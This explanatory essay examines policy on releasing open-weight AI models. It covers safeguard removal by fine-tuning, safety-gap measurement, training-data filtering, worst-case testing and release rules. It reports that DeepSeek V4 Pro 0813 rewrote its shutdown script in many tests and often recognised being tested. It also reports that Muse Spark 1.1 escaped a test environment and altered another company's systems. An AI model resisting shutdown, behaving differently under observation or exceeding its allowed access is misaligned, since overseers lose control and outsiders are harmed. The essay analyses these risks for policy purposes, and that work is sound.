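The number of flaws that defenders repaired does not show how many attacks the restricted release prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Attackers might never have found some of those flaws, or might have found them and preferred an easier way in, such as a stolen password.

Figures on real attacks do not show whether restricting access has prevented them. The number of published flaws rose sharply in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers exploited did not grow compared with the year before, according to an interview with Garrity by Open Source Security (2026). VulnCheck later traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the purpose of the project was to prevent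 attacks, so its success would also lead to a low number. And because Anthropic normally waits for a patch before it publishes a flaw, the 442 provide little evidence about the thousands of reported flaws that remain unpatched.

The publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November allows a rough comparison of attacks before and after. If attacks on small, poorly defended networks rise sharply in the following months, the earlier restrictions probably prevented or delayed some. If they do not, it will be hard to tell whether defenders used the time before publication well or attackers had little use for the model.

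## Can open weights be made safe before they are published?

A provider that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who uses the model and how. Any lasting protection must be built into the weights and survive users' attempts to remove it. No known method fully achieves this. The most promising one is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This has worked well for biology in small models, but when Moonshot tried it for hacking in a very large model, it had only a modest effect.

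### Why ordinary safeguards fail

Filters and monitoring run on the provider's servers, so someone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. A provider can publish its filters alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues think can be very valuable, but users can choose not to run them.

Published filters are still useful to people who want them. A hospital that runs an open-weight model has good reason to install one, because it doesn't want the model to give patients dangerous advice.

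Trained refusals come with the weights, but further training can often undo them because they mostly change what the model says and leave its knowledge in place. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which even further training on harmless examples weakened a model's refusals. A firm could therefore weaken a model's refusals by accident while adapting it for customer service, and then offer the altered model to the public.

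Researchers have also tried to make trained models forget dangerous knowledge (unlearning) and to build refusals that resist tampering. Neither approach has held up well. Further training can bring back the forgotten knowledge, and small changes to the attacker's training setup have defeated safeguards designed to resist tampering. A developer who tests a defence against only one version of an attack may therefore think it is much stronger than it is.

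Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic goal is to make undoing them so expensive or difficult that few people manage it.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI built a set of tools to measure how much a model's safety depends on safeguards that users can remove. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. The safety gap is how much that capability increases when someone removes the safeguards.

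A direct measurement would need realistic questions about weapons and attacks, with expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous, so they measured willingness and knowledge separately.

For willingness, they wrote 1,111 harmful questions with the help of a language model: 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. Another model judged whether each answer complied. For knowledge, they used an existing set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related topics that are harmless in themselves. They recorded whichever option the model considered most likely, even if it would have preferred to refuse, so that a refusal would not look like ignorance. They then multiplied the two results:

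effective dangerous capability = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of harmful requests obeyed

The numbers in this example are invented. All three models obey 10% of harmful requests with their safeguards and 95% without them.

| Model | Correct answers | Capability with safeguards | Capability without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 3% | 28.5% | 25.5 points |
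| Medium | 50% | 5% | 47.5% | 42.5 points |
| Large | 80% | 8% | 76% | 68 points |

The refusals work equally well in each model, but the gap grows because the larger models contain more knowledge. With the safeguards on, the three models look almost equally safe.

Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in real models when they tested Meta's Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The gap widened as the models got larger. A provider that tests its model only with the safeguards in place will therefore underestimate the danger most when the model is most capable. When the toolkit came out, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

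The test is a crude measure, better for comparing models than for estimating how much harm any of them could do. If each question has four options, a model that answers every question at random would still score about 25%, so the results for the smallest models partly reflect guessing. Choosing the right option is also much easier than guiding someone through an attack.

A small safety gap also doesn't mean a model is safe. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so it had no working safeguards to remove and its safety gap on those tasks was roughly zero.

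### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If knowledge is hard to remove from a model, the provider can try to keep the model from learning it. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. A provider can remove dangerous material from that text before training starts.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether filtering training data can make open-weight models safer. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. A quick keyword search picked out suspicious documents and a slower classifier checked them, which kept the computing needed for filtering below 1% of that used for training. The filtering also removed many harmless documents.

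The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. (Each step adjusts the model's weights slightly, based on a batch of examples.) Safeguards added after pretraining had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

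At about three-quarters of a word per token, 300 million tokens would fill more than 2,000 books. Collecting that much text on one dangerous subject is a serious obstacle, but a group that already had it would need little computing power. Training usually takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so a single high-end AI chip could run the largest of these attacks in less than a day.

The filtered models could also still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or a search tool found it. Filtering therefore does little to stop a specialist who already has the right papers and wants help applying them. It probably hinders a novice more, because the novice doesn't know which papers to look for and the model can't identify them from memory. That is still useful, since much of the worry about AI and biological weapons concerns novices.

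#### Would it work in a leading model?

Kimi K3 is about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. They also point to evidence that language models can work out general knowledge from scattered information, so a model might reconstruct something dangerous from documents that each look harmless.

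Even a very accurate filter makes many mistakes on a large enough training set. Suppose the set contains a billion documents, 100,000 of them dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous documents and wrongly removes 1% of the others leaves 1,000 dangerous ones in the data and throws out about 10 million harmless ones. Filtering is harder when the text is in hundreds of languages. If the filter fails, the provider may not find out until the end of a long and expensive training run.

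According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found that one version of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, a larger model. That result is hard to compare with *Deep Ignorance* because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the method matter a great deal.

### Moonshot's attempt with hacking

Moonshot tried filtering on a leading open-weight model in 2026. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model was steadily getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in two stages of training. Some was in the general data for mid-training, which comes between pretraining and the final training. The rest was a set of exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed the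 security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then compared the filtered model with a similar version trained on all the data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to write an exploit that could run any code despite the program's defences. With three attempts at each task, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% and the filtered one 81.0%, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) also reports.

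The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But a model that succeeds four times out of five is nearly as useful to an attacker as one that succeeds nine times out of ten, especially if the attacker can try another flaw after a failure. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, so Moonshot only slowed the growth of this ability.

Whether the difference is likely to be due to chance depends on the number of tasks. The percentages fit 17 and 19 successes out of 21, a difference that could easily be chance, but they also fit 162 and 181 out of 200, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

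Moonshot also began filtering late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The filtering could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models were never trained on the filtered text. Kimi K3's weights have also been public since July, so someone with enough computing power could train that model on the security exercises that Moonshot left out.

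The filtered model later matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated company networks. This is consistent with Moonshot's result, because AISI did not test exploit writing. AISI also did not test the unfiltered version, so we don't know whether filtering affected performance on the networks. But even with the security material removed from its training, the model could still carry out a complete attack on a simulated network that had some security measures but no active defenders.

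Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it said that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's results are compatible with that claim, since Mythos 5 was about five months old when the weights came out. The rule is weak because its limit rises whenever a closed model improves. A provider could follow it and still publish a very dangerous model, as long as someone else had already offered a more dangerous one through an API.

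### Why biology may be easier to filter than hacking

Casper and colleagues think filtering training data works best when a provider removes a whole field of science or engineering. A model can be excellent at programming, law or accounting without knowing much about viruses, so the provider can remove a lot of virology without most customers noticing.

Hacking skills are harder to separate from the skills customers want. To write an exploit, a model must read unfamiliar code, work out how the program handles unusual inputs, run experiments and fix its own mistakes. Programmers use the same skills every day to find and repair bugs. A model would keep these skills even if exploit-writing exercises and articles about famous attacks were removed from its training data. Removing the skills would ruin the model for programming, one of the main uses Moonshot advertises.

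The missing ability is also easier to restore in hacking than in biology. A model can practise exploits on a computer, which can check at once whether each one worked, and it can repeat this thousands of times without any dangerous text to learn from. In biology, someone would have to find the missing knowledge or produce it through slow laboratory work.

Filtering hurts defenders too. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at showing which flaws are serious. In biology, filtering most hurts scientists who study dangerous pathogens for legitimate reasons. There are far fewer of them than programmers, so a provider could more easily vet them and give them access to an unfiltered model.

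The case for filtering biology applies mainly to general chatbots. A provider can't remove biology from a model designed to predict the behaviour of proteins or viruses without defeating the model's purpose.

Filtering looks even weaker against loss of control. That danger comes partly from a model's tendencies, such as whether it resists being switched off, so there may be no body of facts to remove. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has not produced durable safeguards even for simpler tendencies, such as using toxic language or refusing harmful requests.

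### Testing for the worst case

A provider that can't make a model safe can at least find out how dangerous it could become before deciding whether to publish it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Acting as attackers, the researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. The biology version could also browse the web.

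The altered gpt-oss models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level in both biology and hacking. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance either field. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a much better test than checking whether the finished model refuses harmful questions. OpenAI's researchers knew the model well and had more computing power than most attackers, so they may have got more out of it than a typical criminal could. But they had to stop before release, while attackers can keep the weights indefinitely and use training methods, tools and data that did not exist during the tests.

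Comparing a new model with existing ones can also miss large increases in capability that build up over many releases, each of which adds little to what people can already do. If ten models in a row are each 5% more capable than the one before, the tenth is about 55% more capable than the first.

DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of its open-weight model V4 Pro 0813 in 2026, but the results came out too late to affect the model's release. DeepSeek released the model on 13 August, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) in late November. Concordia AI said it agreed its fee in advance and that DeepSeek had no say in the findings.

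Concordia AI tested the model with and without guardrails, extra protections that a provider can put around it. Without guardrails, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% when they were in place. Concordia AI also found that the model had only limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act secretly over long periods, so these results are not evidence that it could escape human control.

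These tests may not even show how the model behaves in ordinary use. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised when it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown tests, and advised caution in interpreting those results. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual or treat the situation as a game with no real consequences.

If the result carries over to real use, a company that downloads the model gets the version that interfered in 40% of cases. Unlike a criminal, the company wants the shutdown to work. It can add its own guardrails and keep the shutdown controls on a separate system that the model has no permission to change.

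Concordia AI also tested the model against deliberate misuse, using jailbreaks that adapted to its defences. These lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest improvement in biology, but an attacker who runs the model privately can leave them out. The assessment found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas it covered, but warned that a less capable model can still be riskier to release if its safeguards are weak.

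Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model only through an API and did not alter the weights. Its test "without guardrails" therefore covered the model as DeepSeek had trained it, including any refusals it had learned. OpenAI went further in its test of gpt-oss and retrained the model to make it more dangerous.

DeepSeek has since promised to test earlier. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy from 3 December that requires the company to test every model without its external guardrails before publishing the weights. DeepSeek will also approve the weights separately from the hosted service, with stricter conditions for more capable models. This could catch a problem like the shutdown result while DeepSeek can still withhold the weights. But testers will not see the most dangerous version someone could make from the model unless they also retrain it as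 an attacker would.

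## What if other providers do not restrict their models?

Even if one provider withholds a dangerous model, the capability can become public, because any other provider able to build an equivalent model can publish it. The more such providers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will, even if all of them are careful.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose *n* providers can each build a model with some dangerous capability, and each publishes the weights with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The chance that none of them publishes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

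| Capable providers | At least one release if *p* = 10% | At least one release if *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |

If each of the ten providers halved its own probability of a release, the chance of at least one release would fall only from 65% to 40%. To bring that chance down to 10%, each would have to lower its own probability to about 1%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). They imagined people who all want to do good but may misjudge whether a certain action would help. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic person in effect decides for everyone, and that person is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. Suppose publishing a model would do more harm than good, and each of five providers has an independent one-in-six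 chance of misjudging this. The chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 60%.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position should take the others' views into account, for instance by talking it over or following the majority. A provider that wants to publish when nine equally capable providers have chosen not to should suspect that it has missed something. This advice helps less when the others have commercial reasons for holding back. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models and would probably keep the weights private even if the models were harmless, so Moonshot can learn little about the danger from their decision. The advice also doesn't stop a provider that knows the danger and publishes anyway.

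#### Where the formula goes wrong

Providers do not decide independently. If they all rely on the same safety tests, they will tend to reach the same conclusion. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance of a release would be 10%, the same as with one provider. But any mistake in the tests would affect all ten decisions.

Competition, by contrast, makes a provider more likely to release its model, even before any rival has done so. A provider that expects a rival to publish next month has less reason to hold back.

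Providers also differ in how cautious they are, and the chance of a release depends mostly on the least cautious one. If nine providers each have a 1% chance of publishing and the tenth has a 50% chance, the chance of at least one release is 54%. Persuading the nine never to publish would only lower it to 50%.

Providers also decide repeatedly whether to publish. Suppose each of five providers decides once a year, with a 10% chance of publishing each time. The first release then comes after 2.4 years on average. If one of the five rules out publishing, the average rises to 2.9 years, and if all five halve their probability, it rises to 4.4. In this example, a single provider's restraint delays the first release by about six months. That could help people repairing software but does little for a country that needs years to prepare for a new biological weapon.

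The number of capable providers depends on the field. Only a few companies can train a leading general model, but many university laboratories could train a small, specialised biology model, and researchers often publish their models. Both *n* and *p* could therefore be higher in biology than in hacking.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues centered *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) on how much harm the next release adds once one provider has published a dangerous model. They objected to studies that examined whether an open-weight model could help with something harmful without checking whether a search engine or an existing model would help just as much.

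The method proposed by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues starts by naming a specific threat, such as emails that trick people into giving up passwords. The analyst works out how serious the threat is without the new model and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence of how much risk the model adds, considers how easily people could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. For email fraud, the main obstacle may be getting past spam filters and persuading people to click, so a model that writes better emails could add less risk than it seems to. They found that most of the research they reviewed did not establish how much risk open models added.

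Judging a model only by the risk it adds to what is already available helps avoid blaming it for information that anyone can find in a library. This method works less well as a rule for deciding what to publish, because each release changes the starting point for the next. The first provider to publish a capability accounts for nearly all the added risk, so the tenth can truthfully say that it adds very little.

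The same reasoning can make providers publish earlier. If a provider expects a rival to release an equivalent model in five months, it may hold itself responsible only for the extra harm during those five months. If the rival reasons the same way, both may publish now, although each would have waited if it had trusted the other to wait.

### DeepSeek's tiers

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 turned this kind of comparison into a release rule. ChinaTechNews describes four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models available through an API. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek grades each area separately, so a model with ordinary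 overall scores can still fall into the highest tier for hacking.

| Tier | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard procedures, including tests without external guardrails |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
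| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval and a red-line analysis that documents a safety margin |

DeepSeek based its red lines, the levels of danger it does not want its models to reach, on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For L2 models, it gives priority to safeguards that keep working after release, according to Cheng (程, 2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability (iFeng Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026), *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*).

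#### How the limits move

Both tier boundaries depend on what other companies do. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a hacking test and the strongest closed model scores 70. A new DeepSeek model that scores 55 is in L2 and needs the extra analysis. If a rival then releases an open-weight model that scores 60, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, although it hasn't changed.

Small improvements in capability can add up to a large one. If DeepSeek and a rival followed the same policy and took turns publishing a model three points better than the last, ten releases would take open-weight models from 50 to 80. As long as closed models stayed ahead, every release would be in L2 and would add only three points to what was already available.

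The red lines are meant to stop this, since they stay the same whatever rivals publish. But DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only for models at L2 or above. If a rival published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could classify a slightly weaker model of its own as L1 and skip the analysis. Cheng reports that DeepSeek will record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, which could reveal a long series of small increases. The published accounts give no cumulative total at which DeepSeek would stop.

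A weaker model can also add to the danger if it is much cheaper. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, was worse at hacking than GLM-5.2 in AISI's July tests but far cheaper to run. For attacks that both can carry out, the weaker model would let a criminal try far more targets for the same money.

The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much timing can matter. It matched Mythos 5, so in June it would probably have been in L3 for hacking under DeepSeek's rules. By the time Moonshot published the weights in November, GPT-6 Astra had solved a range that Kimi K3.1 Pro could not. That would have put Kimi K3.1 Pro in L2, so it would have needed less justification than in June even though it could do the same damage.

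DeepSeek's upper boundary, like Moonshot's rule for Kimi K3.1 Pro, depends on closed models that people can reach through an API. If American companies kept their strongest models entirely in-house, that boundary would stay lower and DeepSeek would have to meet its strictest conditions sooner.

#### What the tiers may miss

Loss of control is hard to rank this way because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Liu (刘, 2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so from one that does. But Liu describes L1 in terms of a model's capabilities, while Cheng describes it in terms of risk, and the choice could change how a model is ranked. Ranked by capability alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 would be in L1, since Concordia AI found it less capable than the best open-weight models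 in every area it tested. However, Concordia AI also found that the model often rewrote its own shutdown script.

Outsiders would have trouble checking DeepSeek's decisions because the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, legal and product, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires a model's evaluators to be independent of those who manage its release, and each model must come with a public statement of the risks covered and the reasons for release. These measures are useful, but the company still makes the release decision itself.

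#### The missing document

The policy disappeared from DeepSeek's website the day after it was published. Guancha (观察者网, 2026), in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, compared the site's transparency page on 3 and 4 December and found the document gone. Its article relied on a copy that other users had saved. A later ChinaTechNews article still described the policy as DeepSeek's and did not mention the removal.

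DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy, taken it down to revise it or made a mistake with the website. It had given no known public explanation by 5 December. Until it gives one, the document is better evidence of what DeepSeek was considering than of rules it will follow.

### Escape clauses in Western policies

American and British developers wrote similar reasoning into their policies before DeepSeek did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

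Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 presents some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, uses the test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A Meta model could therefore become acceptable under this test if a rival released a model with similar abilities.

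| Policy | What a rival's release can change | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Required safeguards | Safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Required safeguards | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and lobby for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether some measures are worth adopting alone | No fixed limit |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the model's contribution to a threat is unique | No fixed limit |
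| DeepSeek, December 2026 | The tier, and so the conditions for publishing weights | Red lines, from L2 upwards |

OpenAI's clause is the most carefully written because it prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards all the way to a rival's level. If two companies both promised to stay safer than each other, neither could justify weakening its safeguards further by saying that the other had just weakened its own. Under the weaker clauses, one company can loosen its rules because of a rival, and the rival can then cite that change as a reason to loosen its own.

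These clauses also have a reasonable purpose. If a dangerous ability is already available to everyone, blocking a security researcher from using it on a monitored service may do more harm than good. But a company that profits from loosening its rules should not be the only judge of whether the ability is already that widely available.

Companies sometimes hold back while their rivals continue. Guancha reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. A two-month pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a model for good, so it is weak evidence that companies would give one up.

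### Can rules bind every provider?

A law can make restraint less risky for a company by stopping its rivals from publishing too, but it has to cover the rivals most likely to publish. Suppose ten capable providers each had an independent 10% chance of publishing. Laws that completely stopped six of them would reduce the chance of at least one release from 65% to 34%. The reduction would be much smaller if the four providers outside the law's reach were the least cautious.

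#### The United States

MacCarthy wrote in August that the US government's voluntary review of advanced models "apparently" leaves out open-weight models. This is uncertain because the administration has revealed little about the programme. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so if the review does exclude them, it covers only models that a company can still switch off.

MacCarthy's example of the problem is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, the model reached the internet because an outside testing firm had misconfigured the test environment, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in giving that version less scrutiny, since more people will be able to use and alter it.

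One objection is that reviewing an open-weight model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that users can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning. A better reply is that reviewers could test the model with its safeguards removed and block publication if it is too dangerous. The objection is a strong reason not to approve a model just because it refuses harmful requests, but a weak reason to skip the review.

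#### Export controls

An export control is a legal limit on what people may send abroad or give to foreigners. In AI, the US has mostly applied these controls to the chips used to train models. A rule issued in January 2025 would have extended them to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. It excluded open-weight models, as the law firm King & Spalding explains in *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

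The directive that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June 2026 raised a different legal problem, because Anthropic was not sending the weights abroad. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. If this is not an export, the government would need another legal basis to control a hosted model this way.

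Publishing weights looks much more like an export, but by then it is too late to control who receives them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. One is an American company's decision to publish. Others are the chips that foreign companies need for training and the large American cloud services that many people would use to run a model as big as Kimi K3.

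American law can stop an American company from publishing a model, but Moonshot does not need US approval to publish its weights in Beijing. Chip controls can slow the development of Moonshot's next model but cannot affect one it has already trained. Limits on cloud services would not affect people who run a model on their own computers. According to an essay in Just Security, export controls may gain time but are unlikely to decide who leads in AI when developers around the world can adapt and share open models.

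#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the broadest binding rules considered here. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and protect it against theft. The Act exempts some open-source models from paperwork, but not from these duties. It also covers foreign companies, including Chinese ones, that put a model on the EU market.

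Enforcement is harder. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. A company with European customers has a lot to lose from that, but one that gives its weights away and earns its money elsewhere has less. A withdrawal order also would not delete copies that people already have.

Measuring danger by the amount of computing can also miss small models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that many models small enough to run on ordinary computers fall below the threshold for the strictest duties. A small, specialised biology model would also fall below it.

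#### China

China matters most here because its companies published the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. They were written for chatbots and similar products, and a foreign hacker running downloaded weights is not using such a service.

So far, the clearest limits on publishing dangerous weights have come from the companies themselves. These include DeepSeek's policy and Moonshot's attempt to filter its training data. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also said they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of open weights. If four large companies all took such steps, a fifth that refused would stand out, and the Chinese government would have an existing standard to enforce. But Liu doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises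 when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. The obvious test would be a model that falls into DeepSeek's highest tier but could win back customers from a rival.

MacCarthy thinks the US and China could agree on narrow, technical limits, as they already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scams. He also suggests that the US require any model sold there, open or closed, to meet its safety rules, which would give China a reason to negotiate. The comparison with child abuse is only partly encouraging, because both governments may want hacking ability for themselves, while neither gains much from protecting child abuse networks.

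### People who modify models

Even if a law bound every company that trains a leading model, someone could download a model that passed its tests and make it more dangerous. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways governments could deal with people who fine-tune or otherwise modify someone else's model.

Governments could directly regulate the people and companies that modify models, for example by requiring them to register, update the model's documentation, test it again and replace any safeguards they had weakened. This would suit a hospital supplier that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while adapting it, but it would be useless against someone who removes the refusals to commit a crime and has no intention of registering. There are also many modifiers, and complying with rules that a large company can afford to follow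 could drive a small one out of business.

Alternatively, governments could make the original provider responsible for reducing the risk. Williams and colleagues suggest that a provider could vet the people who want to fine-tune its model, monitor the data they use and cut off anyone who tries to add dangerous knowledge. It could also forbid large modifications, such as those using more than 10% of the original training compute. These measures work only if people fine-tune the model through the provider's API. A provider that publishes its weights can still test what modification might do, warn users and choose a licence. It can also leave a buffer by publishing only if the model would remain safe enough after the improvements others are likely to make.

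The third approach is to leave the law mostly as it is, clarify when people who modify models must pay for harm they cause, and issue voluntary guidance. The threat of a lawsuit could make a company more careful, but it is unlikely to worry an anonymous hacker. Compensation would also come too late for the victims of a pandemic.

Williams and colleagues favour combining voluntary guidance with duties on original providers, and would add direct rules for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That seems right for companies, but limiting the risk from anonymous individuals who download model weights depends almost entirely on whether the original provider publishes them.

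The EU's approach shows how hard it is to decide which modifiers of AI models the rules should cover. Under guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

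Removing safeguards takes far less computation. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing under $0.20, were enough to undermine the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on ten examples of 1,000 tokens each, five times over, would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ calculations, roughly one hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold. A threshold low enough to cover such training would also cover almost every hobbyist who trains a model to write in a different style.

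A narrow ban can avoid this problem by targeting the purpose of the modified model instead of its size. Williams and colleagues mention a British proposal to criminalise AI models optimised to make sexual abuse images of children. Such a model has no legitimate use, so the law does not have to separate good owners from bad ones. The same approach would not work for models optimised to find software flaws, because security teams need them too.

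### The case against restriction

Gomes argues that restricting open models can make the world less safe by pushing people to use AI where nobody can monitor it. If governments or companies take away a tool without offering a good alternative, some users will find it through informal channels and others will turn to foreign providers with looser rules. Regulators would then know less about how people use AI.

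There is some evidence that people get around restrictions. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that Gomes cites, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. US authorities also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

Neither example shows that restriction increased the danger. The employees were probably trying to save time at work, and most would have no use for a model that can hack power stations. The smuggled chips were worth less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Other smuggling networks may have escaped detection, but a company that has to smuggle its chips still pays more and gets fewer.

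The events of June 2026 fit Gomes's argument better. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the US directive and advertised it as a model that any business in any country could download and use. According to an article in Lawfare, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, based on Alibaba's Qwen, a day later. Both models must have been in preparation before the directive, so it did not cause them, but it gave foreign customers a good reason to choose a model that the US government could not switch off.

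#### Who loses access

Restriction also concentrates power among those who already have the most computing capacity. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters and China about 15%. A country without such clusters cannot train its own leading model. It can download one or send its hospitals' and ministries' data to a foreign company that may cut off the service.

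This affects defence as well as independence. Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing covered organisations in more than 15 countries, which left defenders in most of the world without the vetted model. Attackers also target organisations outside those countries. A water company in a country with no Glasswing members may run the same software as one in the United States. If that software has a flaw that has not been patched yet, an open-weight model may be the company's best tool for finding it.

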